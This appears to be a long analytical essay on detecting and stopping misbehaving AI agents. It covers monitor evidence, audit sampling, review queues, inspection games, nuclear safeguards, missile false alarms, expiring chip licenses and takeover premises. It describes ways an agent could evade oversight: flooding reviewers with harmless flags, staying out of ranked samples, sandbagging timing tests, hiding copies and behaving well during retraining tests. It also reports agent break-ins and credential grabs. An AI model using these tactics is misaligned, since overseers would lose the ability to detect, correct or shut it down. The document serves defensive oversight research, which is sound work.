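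The false alarm rate affects the delay much less than evidence does, because the delay grows only with the logarithm of *N*. Suppose a company runs 20,000 agents at 170 actions an hour each. With one false alarm per million actions, its staff would receive more than three an hour. Reducing this to one a day requires an *N* of about 82 million, which lengthens the delay at *E* = 0.1 from 49 minutes to 64. Removing about 80 false alarms a day is worth the extra 15 minutes, especially if staff would otherwise stop taking alerts seriously.

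Detection will usually be slower than the formula suggests. The formula assumes that the monitor knows both sets of probabilities and that each action is independent of the last, but nobody has a reliable list of what a misbehaving agent does. If the agent misbehaves in a way the designers did not expect, its actions give the monitor less evidence. The formula also leaves out the time it takes to notify someone and for that person to understand the alert. At *E* = 0.1, OpenAI's two limits could more than double the delay, but at 0.001 they would barely change it.

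### Trusted monitors and what they understand

How much evidence an action provides depends partly on the monitor. A capable model may recognize that a piece of code opens a backdoor into a server, while a weaker one may classify it as routine maintenance. The same actions might then provide 0.1 units of evidence to the first model and 0.001 to the second, so detection would take 49 minutes with the first and more than three days with the second.

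A trusted monitor runs on a model that its developers judge unlikely to cooperate secretly with the agent it watches. Usually they trust the model because it is weaker than the agent, and so less able to recognize or take an opportunity to cooperate. But that weakness also limits what the monitor understands, and the gap between monitor and agent widens whenever developers train a stronger agent and keep the old monitor.

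A monitor as capable as the agent would understand more than a weaker one but might share the agent's blind spots. GPT-5.6 Sol's errors in reading the Hugging Face transcripts and the Anthropic monitor's failure to catch the PyPI incident may be examples. Both can be explained without assuming that the monitor intended to help the agent.

Developers can run both kinds of monitor, and the formula suggests that this adds little delay. To keep the total number of false alarms the same, each monitor may raise only half as many, which adds about seven actions to the delay at *E* = 0.1. It is harder to handle an alert that only the stronger monitor raises, because staff have to decide whether to believe an alert from a model they do not fully trust, about behavior that the trusted model is too weak to assess.

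Chain of thought makes a weak monitor more useful, because reading a plan takes less skill than working it out from code. The agents that attacked Hugging Face wrote their plans so openly that a much weaker model could probably have flagged them. This works only while models keep writing down what they intend. Research by Anthropic and others, cited in Fortune, found that a model's chain of thought did not always reflect its real aims. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told the magazine that the company designs its training to minimize the chance that models learn to lie in their reasoning, but OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor. A monitor therefore gets less evidence from each action, and under the formula, halving that evidence doubles the delay.

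Some detectors require no understanding of the agent. OpenAI is adding deception-based tripwires to its research systems. A typical tripwire is a fake password that no legitimate task requires. If a misbehaving agent is a million times more likely than a normal one to use it, a single use carries 13.8 units of evidence and sets off the alarm immediately. The agents in July tested leaked passwords wherever they found them, so they would probably have tried a fake one too. But a tripwire detects only agents that touch it, so a fake password would not have revealed the September agent, which sent its messages through a service that its environment already provided.

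## Human audits on a limited budget, and the example of nuclear safeguards

Automated monitors mostly find what their designers told them to look for, so developers also need people to read some of the records. An audit budget is the number of records people can examine in a given time. In the earlier example, the company's 20,000 agents each take 170 actions an hour, or about 82 million actions a day in total. A reviewer who spends only ten seconds on each action gets through 2,880 in an eight-hour day. The company would need more than 28,000 reviewers to read everything, and about 280 to read 1 percent.

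*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) argues that the volume of AI output is likely to overwhelm human oversight long before the output becomes too difficult for experts to understand. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes at least three quarters of their new code. In leading open-source AI projects, Bodkin and colleagues found that the amount of code rose while reviewers wrote fewer comments per line. They also quote OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore."

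### What a small sample catches

Suppose auditors read a fraction *q* of all actions, chosen at random, and recognize a harmful one with probability *s* when they read it. Each harmful act then has a probability *qs* of exposing the agent. The chance that auditors catch at least one of *n* harmful acts is

1 − (1 − *qs*)ⁿ

The table gives the result when auditors read 1 percent of actions and recognize half of the harmful ones they read.

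| Harmful acts | Chance of catching at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% |
| 10 | 4.9% |
| 100 | 39.4% |
| 1,000 | 99.3% |

A small sample is therefore good at finding harm that accumulates over many acts but very unlikely to catch a single decisive one. On average, an agent commits 200 harmful acts before auditors catch one, which takes more than six months at one act a day. An agent that leaks a record with every action would reach 200 in about 70 minutes, so its detection latency would depend mostly on how soon the auditors read that day's sample.

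The formula assumes that each act gives the auditors an independent chance to catch the agent, which may be too optimistic. If they sample whole runs instead of single actions, and all 1,000 harmful acts belong to one run, the chance of catching the agent is at most 1 percent. Auditors may also share a blind spot. If they always recognize half of the ways an agent can do harm and never recognize the other half, they won't catch an agent that uses only the second half, however often it acts.

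The chance of recognizing harm may also be falling. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomized experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which programmers who learned a new software library with AI assistance became worse at understanding, reading and debugging code. As a remedy, they propose comprehension audits, in which independent auditors pick a piece of research and ask its human contributors to explain how it works without help from an AI. If the contributors cannot, the company must hold back every release that depends on the work until they can.

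Such audits can work with small samples because they look for a widespread problem. Bodkin and colleagues calculate that if a quarter of a company's projects would fail an audit, 17 randomly chosen audits have a 99 percent chance of finding at least one failure. If 5 percent would fail, the company needs 90 audits for the same chance.

Serious misbehavior by agents has been much rarer than that. Auditors would have had to draw about 15,400 of Anthropic's 141,006 test runs at random to have a 50% chance of including one of the six runs behind the break-ins that the company found in July 2026. Reviewing that many runs at half an hour each would have taken one person more than four years of full-time work, and the auditor would still have had to recognize the break-in.

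### False alarms and queues

Companies can save most of this work by having automated monitors select what people read, but false alarms then use up the audit budget. Suppose a monitor checks a million records a day and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of them. At ten minutes each, the 1,000 false alarms take about 167 hours to review, a full day's work for 21 reviewers. Covering weekends too takes about 29 people, each working five days a week.

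If the million records include ten harmful ones and the monitor flags all ten, 99 percent of the flags are still false. A reviewer who clears 48 flags a day would see a harmful record about every two days. If reviewers stop taking flags seriously, false alarms lower *s* as well as take up time.

Flags also have to wait their turn, and the wait grows sharply before reviewers reach full capacity. In the simplest queue model, flags arrive at random times, reviews vary in length, and a single reviewer takes flags in order of arrival. If the reviewer can clear μ flags an hour and λ arrive, the average time from a flag's arrival to the end of its review is

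1 / (μ − λ) hours

When a reviewer can clear 10 flags an hour and 8 arrive hourly, the average time from a flag's arrival to the end of its review is 30 minutes, of which the review itself takes six. When 9.9 arrive hourly, the average rises to 10 hours, though this is a long-run figure that a queue starting empty could take months to reach. Idle time keeps the delay short, so a manager who cuts staff because reviewers are idle for a fifth of the day would lengthen it. Adding a second reviewer to the busier queue reduces the average from 10 hours to about 8 minutes.

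An agent that wanted to delay its discovery could exploit this by setting off about two harmless flags an hour, which could lengthen the single reviewer's queue from 30 minutes to 10 hours. Reviewers can guard against this by checking the most serious flags first, provided the monitor ranks flags accurately by severity.

### Why auditors need some randomness

Ranking records by suspicion makes the best use of a small budget as long as nobody adapts to the ranking. Suppose reviewers can read 1,000 of a million daily records, ten of which are harmful. If they choose at random, they have about a 1 percent chance of reading any of the ten. If they read the 1,000 that a monitor ranks most suspicious, and eight of the harmful records are among them, they read all eight. But an agent that learned which actions score low could keep all its harmful acts out of the top 1,000, and the reviewers would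 never see them.

An agent that misbehaves by accident does not adjust in this way. *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) makes the same distinction between factory quality control, which looks for random faults, and inspection games, in which the inspected party breaks the rules strategically. In many of the games it analyzes, the inspector tries to shorten the detection time and the violator tries to lengthen it.

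The theory began with arms control. *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (Dresher, 1962) considers an inspector who may examine only a fixed number of items or events, such as seismic tremors that might be secret nuclear tests. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) extends this model to repeated violations. The inspector has *m* inspections to use over *n* periods, and the potential violator can count them as they happen. Both sides do best by randomizing, because a violator can act between predictable inspections and an inspector can be present for a predictable violation.

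In the simplest version, a violator who is caught has to stop but faces no further penalty. The inspector should then choose the *m* inspection periods at random, with every possible set equally likely. With two inspections in ten weeks, a single violation has a 20 percent chance of being caught, whichever week it happens, which matches the audit formula for *q* = 20% and *s* = 100%.

An inspector can do better still by announcing the odds of inspection in advance. Suppose the inspector can make one inspection in two days. If a violation succeeds, the violator gains 1 and the inspector loses 1. If the inspector catches it, the violator loses 1 and the inspector loses one half, because the agreement has still failed. In von Stengel's solution, the inspector inspects on the first day with probability one third and otherwise on the second. Without a binding announcement, the violator violates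 the agreement on the first day with probability two thirds, and a violation succeeds 56 percent of the time.

Now suppose the inspector commits to the same odds and uses a roulette wheel that the other side can check. The violator now gains nothing by acting on the first day instead of waiting, and a slightly higher chance of inspection would make acting then worse than waiting. The violator therefore obeys the rules while an inspection remains. A violation succeeds only if the inspector has already used the inspection on the first day, which happens 33 percent of the time. Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, call this inspector leadership. It requires a real commitment, because an inspector who expects good behavior would rather save the inspection.

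Developers have one advantage over this inspector, whom the factory manager can see arrive. An AI agent normally cannot see which of its records people read, so it does not know when the audit budget has run out. A developer could announce the audit rate but keep secret which records it selects.

Random audits also measure what the ranking misses. If reviewers reserve 100 of their 1,000 daily readings for random records, any one hidden act has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being read, which is too low to deter much. But if one in 10,000 of the unflagged records is harmful, the random readings have a 97 percent chance of including at least one within a year. Bodkin and colleagues likewise want auditors to choose some projects at random to track trends, and to rely on signs of risk when failures are rare. Under their proposal, auditors could not skip a randomly selected project.

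Auditors must also decide how thinly to spread their time. According to *Efficient distributions of arms-control inspection effort*, an inspector facing two parties should divide the effort between them if each extra hour of inspection adds less to the chance of detection than the last, and should concentrate on one, chosen at random, if each hour adds more. Long agent transcripts probably resemble the case where each hour adds more, up to a point. If an auditor recognizes 2 percent of harmful acts in a one-minute skim and 50 percent in a ten-minute reading, careful reading finds two and a half times as many per hour.

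### How nuclear inspectors set deadlines

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear plants to verify that states are not diverting material to weapons. In its 2022 safeguards glossary, the IAEA describes the aim as deterring states "through the risk of early detection." How early detection must be depends on the agency's estimate of the "conversion time," which is how long a state would need to turn the material into the metal parts of a bomb.

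The agency also defines a significant quantity for each material, roughly the amount at which it can no longer rule out that a state could build a bomb. The quantities and conversion times in the table are the same in the 2001 and 2022 editions of the glossary. The detection deadlines, which the IAEA calls timeliness goals, come from the 2001 edition.

| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Detection deadline |
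|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same, in unirradiated compounds or mixtures | As above | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same, in irradiated reactor fuel | As above | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The conversion times are based on pessimistic assumptions: the state already has every plant it needs, has tested the process with substitute materials, and has built and tested every part of the bomb except the nuclear material. The estimates exclude the time needed to transport the material and assemble the weapon.

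Conversion time corresponds to the time to disarm in the timing condition, and by that condition some of the deadlines are too long. A state that took plutonium metal just after an inspection could have finished bomb parts about three weeks before the one-month deadline. The 2001 glossary states that detection time should correspond approximately to conversion time, but even when the two match, detection at the deadline leaves almost no time to respond. A system meant to stop a state from building a bomb would need to detect the theft well before then.

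The significant quantity makes sampling much more effective because it sets a minimum number of items the state must tamper with. Suppose a store holds 100 canisters with 2 kg of plutonium each. To obtain 8 kg, a state must empty at least four. Inspectors who check 44 randomly chosen canisters have a 90 percent chance of including an empty one, which is the agency's "high" level of verification. For the "low" level of 20 percent, they need to check only six. The chance of detection is lower if the measurement can miss a defect. The IAEA calculates this chance from the probability of selecting a defective item and the probability of identifying the defect, much like *q* and *s*.

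False alarms use up the inspectors' budget too. The agency's statistical tests therefore have a low false alarm rate, typically 1 percent in the 2022 edition and at most 5 percent in the earlier one. *Inspector Leadership (2009)* adds that both sides want to avoid false alarms, even when their interests otherwise conflict.

The IAEA expects states to adapt to its inspections, and its glossary lists ways they might hide a diversion, including false records, dummy fuel assemblies and material borrowed from another plant for the day of the inspection. Inspectors counter the borrowing by visiting several plants at about the same time. At plants that make reactor fuel, operators file details of their operations almost in real time, and inspectors then arrive at random on short notice. Because the figures are already filed, operators cannot adjust them to suit the inspection. Logs that an AI agent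 cannot change afterwards would serve the same purpose.

### The sites that nobody inspected

Inspections in Iraq failed because they covered the wrong places. Iraq had accepted IAEA safeguards, and inspectors regularly checked the nuclear material it declared, but during the 1980s it also ran a secret program to enrich uranium for weapons. Inspectors uncovered the program only in 1991, after Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War gave them much wider access. *Inspection games in arms control* counts Iraq and North Korea among the perceived failures of the inspection system.

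Stricter deadlines at the declared sites would not have helped. At a site that inspectors never visit, *q* is zero, so the chance of detection is zero however many violations take place. The IAEA acknowledges that its safeguards had focused mainly on material at declared sites. In 1993 it began a program to check whether states' declarations were complete as well as correct. This led in 1997, six years after the discovery in Iraq, to a model agreement called the Additional Protocol, under which states provide more information and access. The AI developers left a similar gap in 2026, when they did little monitoring of test and training runs.

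### What a deadline for AI agents would require

To set a comparable deadline for an AI agent, a developer would first have to name the act it most needs to prevent, such as disabling the controls for shutting the agent down. The developer would then estimate the agent's conversion time, which is how long the agent would need to complete that act after the first step that leaves a trace. People would have to check the records often enough to recognize the attempt and respond within that time.

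Nobody knows how long this is for an AI agent. The agency could print the same conversion times in 2001 and 2022 because the chemistry of plutonium does not change. An agent's speed depends on the model, the number of copies working together, their permissions and the defenses around them, and any of these can change within months. The hand-off time between criminal hacking groups fell from hours to seconds in three years, so a deadline based on the older figure would have become useless.

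AI has no agreed significant quantity either. One administrator password may be enough to take over a badly designed network, while a hundred ordinary passwords may be harmless in a better one. A state must empty several canisters to collect a significant quantity, but auditors cannot assume that a dangerous agent must leave several traces, so *n* in the audit formula might be 1.

The IAEA handles its own uncertainty by assuming that everything except the material is ready. A developer could likewise assume that the agent has a tested plan, working tools and outside machines to copy itself to, and lacks only access. The conversion time could then be very short. On July 19, OpenAI's agents took less than three hours after the alert to obtain credentials for part of the company's monitoring, apparently without aiming to disable it. If the deadline is a few hours, people who read the previous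 day's sample cannot meet it, but they could still catch slower preparations and discover what the monitors miss.

Developers could estimate the conversion time by experiment. Bodkin and colleagues describe a proposal by Chan and others for "oversight red-teaming," in which a company tests whether its oversight would catch an AI directed to sabotage the company's research. The company could use the same exercise to time how long the AI takes to disable a copy of the real shutdown controls. The fastest result would only be an upper limit, because another attempt or a better model might be faster. The company would have to repeat the exercise for every new model, and a model could deliberately work slowly to get a more lenient deadline.

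A developer could also set different deadlines for different levels of access, as the IAEA does for different materials. An agent that can only read public documents is comparable to low-enriched uranium, because both would need many more steps to become dangerous, while an agent with administrator rights is closer to plutonium metal. The IAEA also allows longer deadlines in states that it has concluded have no undeclared nuclear material. To justify longer deadlines on similar grounds, a developer would need good evidence that it knew of every agent it was running and every route those agents had to the internet. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic could have provided that evidence in the first half of 2026.

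## Nuclear early warning: deterrence with minutes to decide

Nuclear inspectors have weeks or months to notice missing plutonium, but officers watching for a missile attack have minutes. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union also had to plan for an attack that would destroy their ability to retaliate, including the leaders who could order it. In terms of the timing condition, the attacker's aim would be disarmament. A state could launch on warning, which means firing before the incoming missiles land, or build forces that would survive the attack and retaliate.

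### From launch to reply

Blair (2019), in *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process*, sets out what would probably happen if Russia fired land-based missiles at the United States.

| Minutes after launch | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 | A satellite detects the heat of the missiles' exhaust |
| 4 | Early-warning teams report how confident they are that the threat is real |
| 4–9 | If confidence is medium or high, officers call the president and any advisers they can reach |
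| 9–10 | A commander briefs the president on the threat and the options |
| 10–15 | Ground radars detect the missiles in flight, and the teams confirm the attack |
| 10–17 | The president deliberates |
| 17–20 | The president gives the order, and the Pentagon sends it out |
| 20–22 | Launch crews check the order and unlock their missiles |
| 22–27 | US land-based missiles leave their silos |
| 27–30 | The first Russian warheads explode |
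| 35–40 | US submarines begin firing |
| 50–60 | US warheads reach Russia |

On these timings, the last American land-based missile leaves its silo at most three minutes before the first Russian warheads explode. The president has about seven minutes to decide, consistent with the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024), which estimates less than ten. Deliberation starts before the radars have confirmed anything, and if confirmation comes at minute 15, only two of those seven minutes remain. Blair adds that senior advisers sometimes fail to join the call in time.

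Submarines can fire from much closer, which leaves less warning. The table combines figures for the United States from the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) with figures for Moscow from two articles by Forden, Podvig and Postol, *False alarm, nuclear danger* (2000) and *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* (2001).

| Attack | Warning system | Warning before impact |
|---|---|---|
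| Land-based missiles on the US | Radar, early 1960s | About 15 minutes |
| Land-based missiles on the US | Satellites, from about 1970 | 25–30 minutes |
| Submarine missiles on the US | Coastal radar, 1960s | 3–7 minutes |
| Land-based missiles on the Soviet Union | Radar | Up to 15 minutes |
| Land-based missiles on the Soviet Union | Satellites, from 1983 | Perhaps 30 minutes |
| Submarine missiles from the Atlantic on Moscow | Radar, 1995 | Less than 10 minutes |
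| Submarine missiles from the Pacific on Moscow | None, 1995 | None |
| Submarine missiles from either ocean on Moscow | None, 2000 | None |

Blair's sequence takes 22 minutes to get the first missile out of its silo. A submarine missile that hits Washington after seven minutes would cut the sequence off before the president had heard the briefing. William Odom, an aide to President Carter's national security adviser, once took a call that mistakenly reported such a missile off the coast of Oregon. According to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call*, he wondered how to use "the remaining four or five minutes."

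### Three false alarms

On November 9, 1979, screens at NORAD, the US-Canadian command that assesses missile warnings, showed a massive Soviet attack. The data came from a simulation staff were using to test NORAD's computers. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape, but the National Security Archive calls this a distortion because nobody could explain how the simulation reached the live displays.

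The simulated data ran for three minutes, according to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*. *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979), a set of memos for President Carter, reports that officers at the Pentagon and the Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles, noticed anomalies within 60 seconds. These officers received data directly from the sensors as well as from NORAD. NORAD's display showed more than 200 incoming submarine-launched missiles, but the radars were working normally and detected none.

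According to the memos, officers judged the attack false in less than six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation gives eight minutes, possibly because it counts until NORAD's own formal assessment. By then ten fighters and the president's airborne command post had taken off, though the president was not aboard.

A faulty 46-cent chip caused the false alarms of June 1980. NORAD constantly tested its lines by sending messages formatted like real attack reports, with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip randomly replaced some of the zeros with twos, according to the Senate report *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980). At 2:26 a.m. on June 3, the Strategic Air Command's display showed two submarine-launched missiles, then more 18 seconds later. Bomber crews ran to their aircraft and started the engines. The display cleared,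 then showed land-based missiles.

All the command posts concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers didn't follow any pattern a real attack would produce, and displays at different command posts showed different attacks. Three days later, NORAD ran its computers in the same configuration to find the fault and set off the same alarm, so the bomber crews started their engines again.

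The false alarm of September 26, 1983, was harder to recognize because the error was in the sensor. Stanislav Petrov was in charge of a bunker near Moscow that checked warnings from a satellite system the Soviet Union had put into service that year. The system reported one American launch, then four more. Forden and colleagues think high clouds over a missile base in Montana had reflected sunlight into the satellite's detector, but this is their reconstruction, not an official finding.

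Petrov judged the alarm false in less than five minutes, largely on a guess. His main reason was that the United States would begin a nuclear war with far more than five missiles. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* adds that he distrusted the new satellites and that ground radar showed nothing unusual. However, radar would not have picked up real missiles until minutes later, so the lack of a radar signal was weak evidence at first. He told the BBC that the alert also seemed suspiciously strong and clear. Under the rules, he was supposed to rely on the computer, but he reported a malfunction. According to BBC's *Stanislav Petrov*, he knew he was right only 23 minutes later, when nothing had exploded.

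In 1979 and 1980, officers could compare a processed warning with the original sensor data. Petrov had no second satellite watching from another angle, so he had to rely on his idea of how an attack would begin. An American planner who knew what Petrov expected could have started with five missiles so that he would dismiss the warning.

### What waiting buys

Ambiguous warnings were routine. Hart and Goldwater count 147 occasions between January 1979 and June 1980, almost two a week, when officers met to evaluate a detection as a possible threat to North America. None of these detections turned out to be an attack. Only four alarms in 1979 and 1980 led to a conference of more senior officials, and none reached the level that would have involved the president.

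A second sensor that works on a different physical principle can remove most of these errors. If satellites produce 50 false alarms a year, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of coinciding with a false attack on the radars, the two would agree on a false attack about once in 200 years. But in Blair's sequence, radar confirmation comes 9 to 14 minutes after the satellite detection. A state that fires without waiting for it acts on a satellite warning that is false about once a week. The calculation also assumes that satellite and radar errors are independent, and it leaves out errors that arise elsewhere in the system. In November 1979, one computer could show a false attack while all the sensors were working properly.

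The designers of the Soviet satellites faced the same choice. Forden and colleagues explain that the satellites observed American missile fields at a shallow angle and in a narrow band of infrared light, which cut out most reflected sunlight but hid a missile for roughly its first minute of flight. The designers accepted this delay to reduce false alarms, and the designer of an AI monitor makes a similar trade by raising the threshold for an alert.

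Warning systems can also show that no attack is happening. On January 25, 1995, Russian radars picked up a scientific rocket launched from Norway that looked like an American submarine missile. Its path was consistent with an attempt to blind the radars before a larger attack. President Boris Yeltsin helped assess the alarm. Forden and colleagues believe Russian leaders were reassured because their satellites detected no launches from American missile fields. Most of those satellites had failed by 2000, so the same rocket would have been harder to dismiss then.

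Some responses don't have to wait for certainty because people can undo them. In June 1980, the bomber crews started their engines within minutes and then shut them down. Hart and Goldwater defend this as prudent, since aircraft on the ground would have had very little time to escape. Pausing an AI agent on an ambiguous alert, as OpenAI's rule now requires, is a similar precaution. If the alert is false, the pause wastes some computing time.

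Precautions can still alarm the other side. The Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev complained to Carter that the 1979 incident was "fraught with a tremendous danger." In 1980 journalists asked whether Soviet officers might see an American alert on their screens and react to it, and a US official could only say he hoped Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones. Defense Secretary Harold Brown told Carter that human judgment would prevent any irreversible action. The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose work the National Security Archive summarizes, is less confident, arguing that the same errors could have turned out much worse during a crisis or a Soviet missile test.

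### Forces that survive the first strike

A state whose weapons will survive an attack doesn't need to decide before the attack arrives. In Blair's sequence, American submarines begin firing 5 to 13 minutes after the first Russian warheads have exploded, when nobody can mistake a faulty chip for an attack. The submarines could wait much longer if an attacker can't find them and an order can still reach them. *Trump and the Nuclear Codes* concludes that deterrence no longer requires the quick launch of land-based missiles, because most US nuclear weapons are on submarines at sea.

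The United States has nevertheless kept the option of launching on warning. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, U.S. forces are always ready to launch promptly if the president authorizes a response to an incoming attack. Documents published by the National Security Archive (2019) show that Carter's Defense Department thought the option strengthened deterrence, presumably because an attacker could not count on hitting the missiles in their silos. Under President Reagan, official policy was to leave Soviet planners very uncertain about whether the United States would launch on warning, without relying on it irrevocably. This gains some of the deterrent effect without a promise to fire on a warning. But the forces still have to be ready to fire, and the Union of Concerned Scientists (2016) argues that this readiness makes a mistaken launch more likely.

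Submarines solve only part of the problem, because someone has to be alive and able to send the order. Hart and Goldwater warned that submarine missiles could destroy many of the ground sensors and command posts early in an attack. The United States relied partly on airborne command posts. In the 1980s the Soviet Union developed Perimeter, a semi-automatic system for use if an attack killed its leaders. If nuclear explosions had occurred and contact with the leadership was lost, a few officers in a deep bunker could launch rockets that transmitted firing orders to missiles in silos.

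Perimeter made responding to a warning less urgent, since killing the leadership would not prevent retaliation. But it left the decision to a few people with extensive automation, which worried Blair when he learned of it.

### Permissions that lapse unless people renew them

An equivalent of missile submarines against AI would be a way to penalize it that still works after people have lost their accounts, their logs and perhaps contact with each other. Offline backups and staff who can work without AI would help people recover, but they wouldn't penalize the AI. A hidden team with the power to cut off a data center might, unless the AI had already copied itself elsewhere. Submarines don't face this problem because the cities they threaten can't move, so the threat lasts long after an attack.

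If an AI needs permission that expires, people may be able to stop it without a counterattack. In one proposal, called offline licensing, an AI chip would run only with a valid license, a short digital message that permits that particular chip to do a fixed amount of work. The issuer signs the license with a secret key, and the chip checks the signature, counts its work and stops when the allowance runs out. People locked out of everything else could then stop the AI by issuing no new licenses, provided it has not also obtained the key.

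A licensing system stops the machines when contact is lost, whereas Perimeter treated lost contact as a reason to strike. A false alarm would idle a data center rather than start a nuclear war, so this response is much safer to automate.

The length of the license determines how much time a hostile AI would have. If an AI locks out the issuers at a random moment in a weekly cycle, its chips will run for another three and a half days on average. Hourly licenses cut this to 30 minutes, but they give staff many more chances to make a mistake. If one renewal in 10,000 failed by accident, weekly renewal would stop the chips about once in 190 years, and hourly renewal almost once a year. A hospital that depends on the chips might well prefer the longer license.

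Such a system would also need a counter that nobody can reset and a chip that stops working when someone tampers with it. The issuer must not hand out licenses months ahead, or an AI could stockpile them. Covering enough chips may be the hardest requirement. Chips already in use were not designed for this, and letting a license lapse will not stop an AI that can move to a large supply of chips that don't need one.

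No licensing system of this kind appears to be in operation for AI chips as of October 2026, though some of the parts are familiar. Cloud providers issue temporary credentials that expire within hours, and Intel has sold server processors with functions that customers unlock by buying a license. These features limit what thieves and customers can do, but their designers did not have to consider an AI that might be running the license issuer's business.

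### An AI that people want to renew

Even a technically perfect license fails if people keep renewing it for an AI that is misbehaving. An AI could misbehave while doing excellent work, and the people responsible would sign every week because they saw no reason to refuse. It would never need to attack the chips or steal the key. With the license, people no longer have to notice a lockout in time, but they still have to notice misbehavior to know when to withhold renewal.

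They might also renew despite having doubts. Suppose a company would lose $10 million a day without its AI, and an engineer reports a suspicious login that may be harmless. Refusing to renew the license would mean accepting a certain loss to avoid an uncertain danger. OpenAI's staff made a similar choice when they let the test run of June 27 continue. As the company hands more of its work to the AI, refusing becomes more expensive. After a few hundred uneventful renewals, someone will probably propose automating them.

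Operators might hesitate to shut down a misbehaving AI system because they have come to depend on it. Nuclear planners had less reason to fear this kind of delay. A president might hesitate to retaliate for other reasons, but the president's staff would not have come to depend on the attacker in their daily work.

A licensing authority could reduce the risk by requiring evidence for each renewal, such as a completed audit, instead of renewing unless someone objects. It could also deliberately let some licenses lapse so that customers can still work without the AI. The people who sign renewals should not profit from the AI's work. In 1980, Hart and Goldwater recommended a comparable separation between the officers who judge whether an attack is under way and those who respond to it. None of these measures would help much if the AI also wrote the evidence the signers read.

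### Where the comparison with missiles fails

A missile launch produces a bright plume that satellites can detect within about a minute, and land-based missiles rise from fields whose locations both sides know. A confirmed warning leaves little doubt about what is happening or who is responsible. But submarines fire from unknown positions, and Blair thinks stealthy Russian cruise missiles launched near the American coast would probably escape detection throughout their flight.

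These exceptions may be the norm with AI agents. A break-in during a hacking test looks like the assigned task, and a developer may not know that its own agents are responsible. OpenAI didn't know this when it contacted Hugging Face on July 17. A state that can still retaliate after being attacked can wait for proof, but waiting doesn't help if the proof never arrives.

A missile alarm is also confirmed or refuted quickly. If Petrov had been wrong to judge the alarm false, explosions would have followed within half an hour, and when none came he could be sure. An AI alert has no such deadline. If nothing bad happens for a month, the alert may have been false, or the agent may still be preparing. Petrov could also reason that nobody starts a nuclear war with only five missiles. Small scale is less reassuring in an AI alert, because an agent might well start by copying one password.

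## Would humans notice before they were disarmed?

Nuclear states can build weapons that survive an attack, but people who threaten an AI would depend mostly on ordinary equipment such as administrator accounts and power switches. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) points out that no single plug would stop a powerful AI system, because such a system runs on many computers at once. The table lists the main threats and how an AI could defeat each one.

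| Threat | What people need to carry it out | How an AI could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Shutting the AI down | Administrator accounts and a list of every machine it runs on | Lock out the administrators, or run a copy they don't know about |
| Cutting the power | Someone at the breakers, or a cooperative utility | Move copies to other sites |
| Cutting network access | Control of the routers and cables serving its machines | Use other routes, or work offline |
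| Deleting or retraining it | Access to every copy, and a reliable test of whether retraining worked | Hide a copy, or behave well during the test |
| Turning other systems against it | A trusted program that can find and remove copies | Take over that program, or evade it |

Most of these threats are easy to carry out while the AI runs only on machines its developer controls. MuleSoft, a Salesforce company, has developed an "Agent Kill Switch" that can halt one request, one agent or a company's whole account, and then block the credentials the agent needs. MuleSoft claims the halt works even if the agent tries to evade it. But blocking credentials would do little to stop a copy that runs elsewhere on credentials nobody knows about.

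### The pessimistic argument

The philosopher Nick Bostrom warned in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* of a "treacherous turn," in which an AI behaves well while it is weak, because people would otherwise shut it down, and turns on them only when it is strong enough to win. If he is right, good behavior by a weak AI is poor evidence of how it will behave when it is stronger.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares tell a story about an AI that secretly copies itself to outside machines and gathers resources before anyone understands what is happening. They don't claim to know how a real takeover would go, but they think people can expect to lose to a much more capable opponent even if they can't predict its moves, as they would against a strong chess program.

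Neither book sets the argument out in exactly this form, but the claim that humans would be disarmed before they noticed needs four premises:

1. A capable AI can prepare without leaving traces that people recognize.
2. The disarming steps take less time than detection and response.
3. Human responses depend on few enough systems that an AI can disable them together.
4. The AI judges its odds good enough to try.

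If each of the four premises had an independent 70 percent chance of being true, the chance that all four were true would be 24 percent. But greater AI capability would make the first three more likely together, so this calculation probably underestimates the chance for a very capable AI.

### Preparing without recognizable traces

Disarming people would take many steps, such as finding the right accounts, getting into them, copying the model somewhere safe and learning who can order a shutdown. Each step could expose the AI. If each has an independent 2 percent chance of exposing it, the AI would complete 50 steps unnoticed 36 percent of the time, and 200 steps only 2 percent of the time.

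Better security could make each step riskier for the AI. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) builds on work at the policy research institute RAND that bases defenses on physical and mathematical limits, which even a superintelligent system could not get around. An AI that cannot break a lock's encryption might have to persuade a person to open the lock, and that person might report the attempt.

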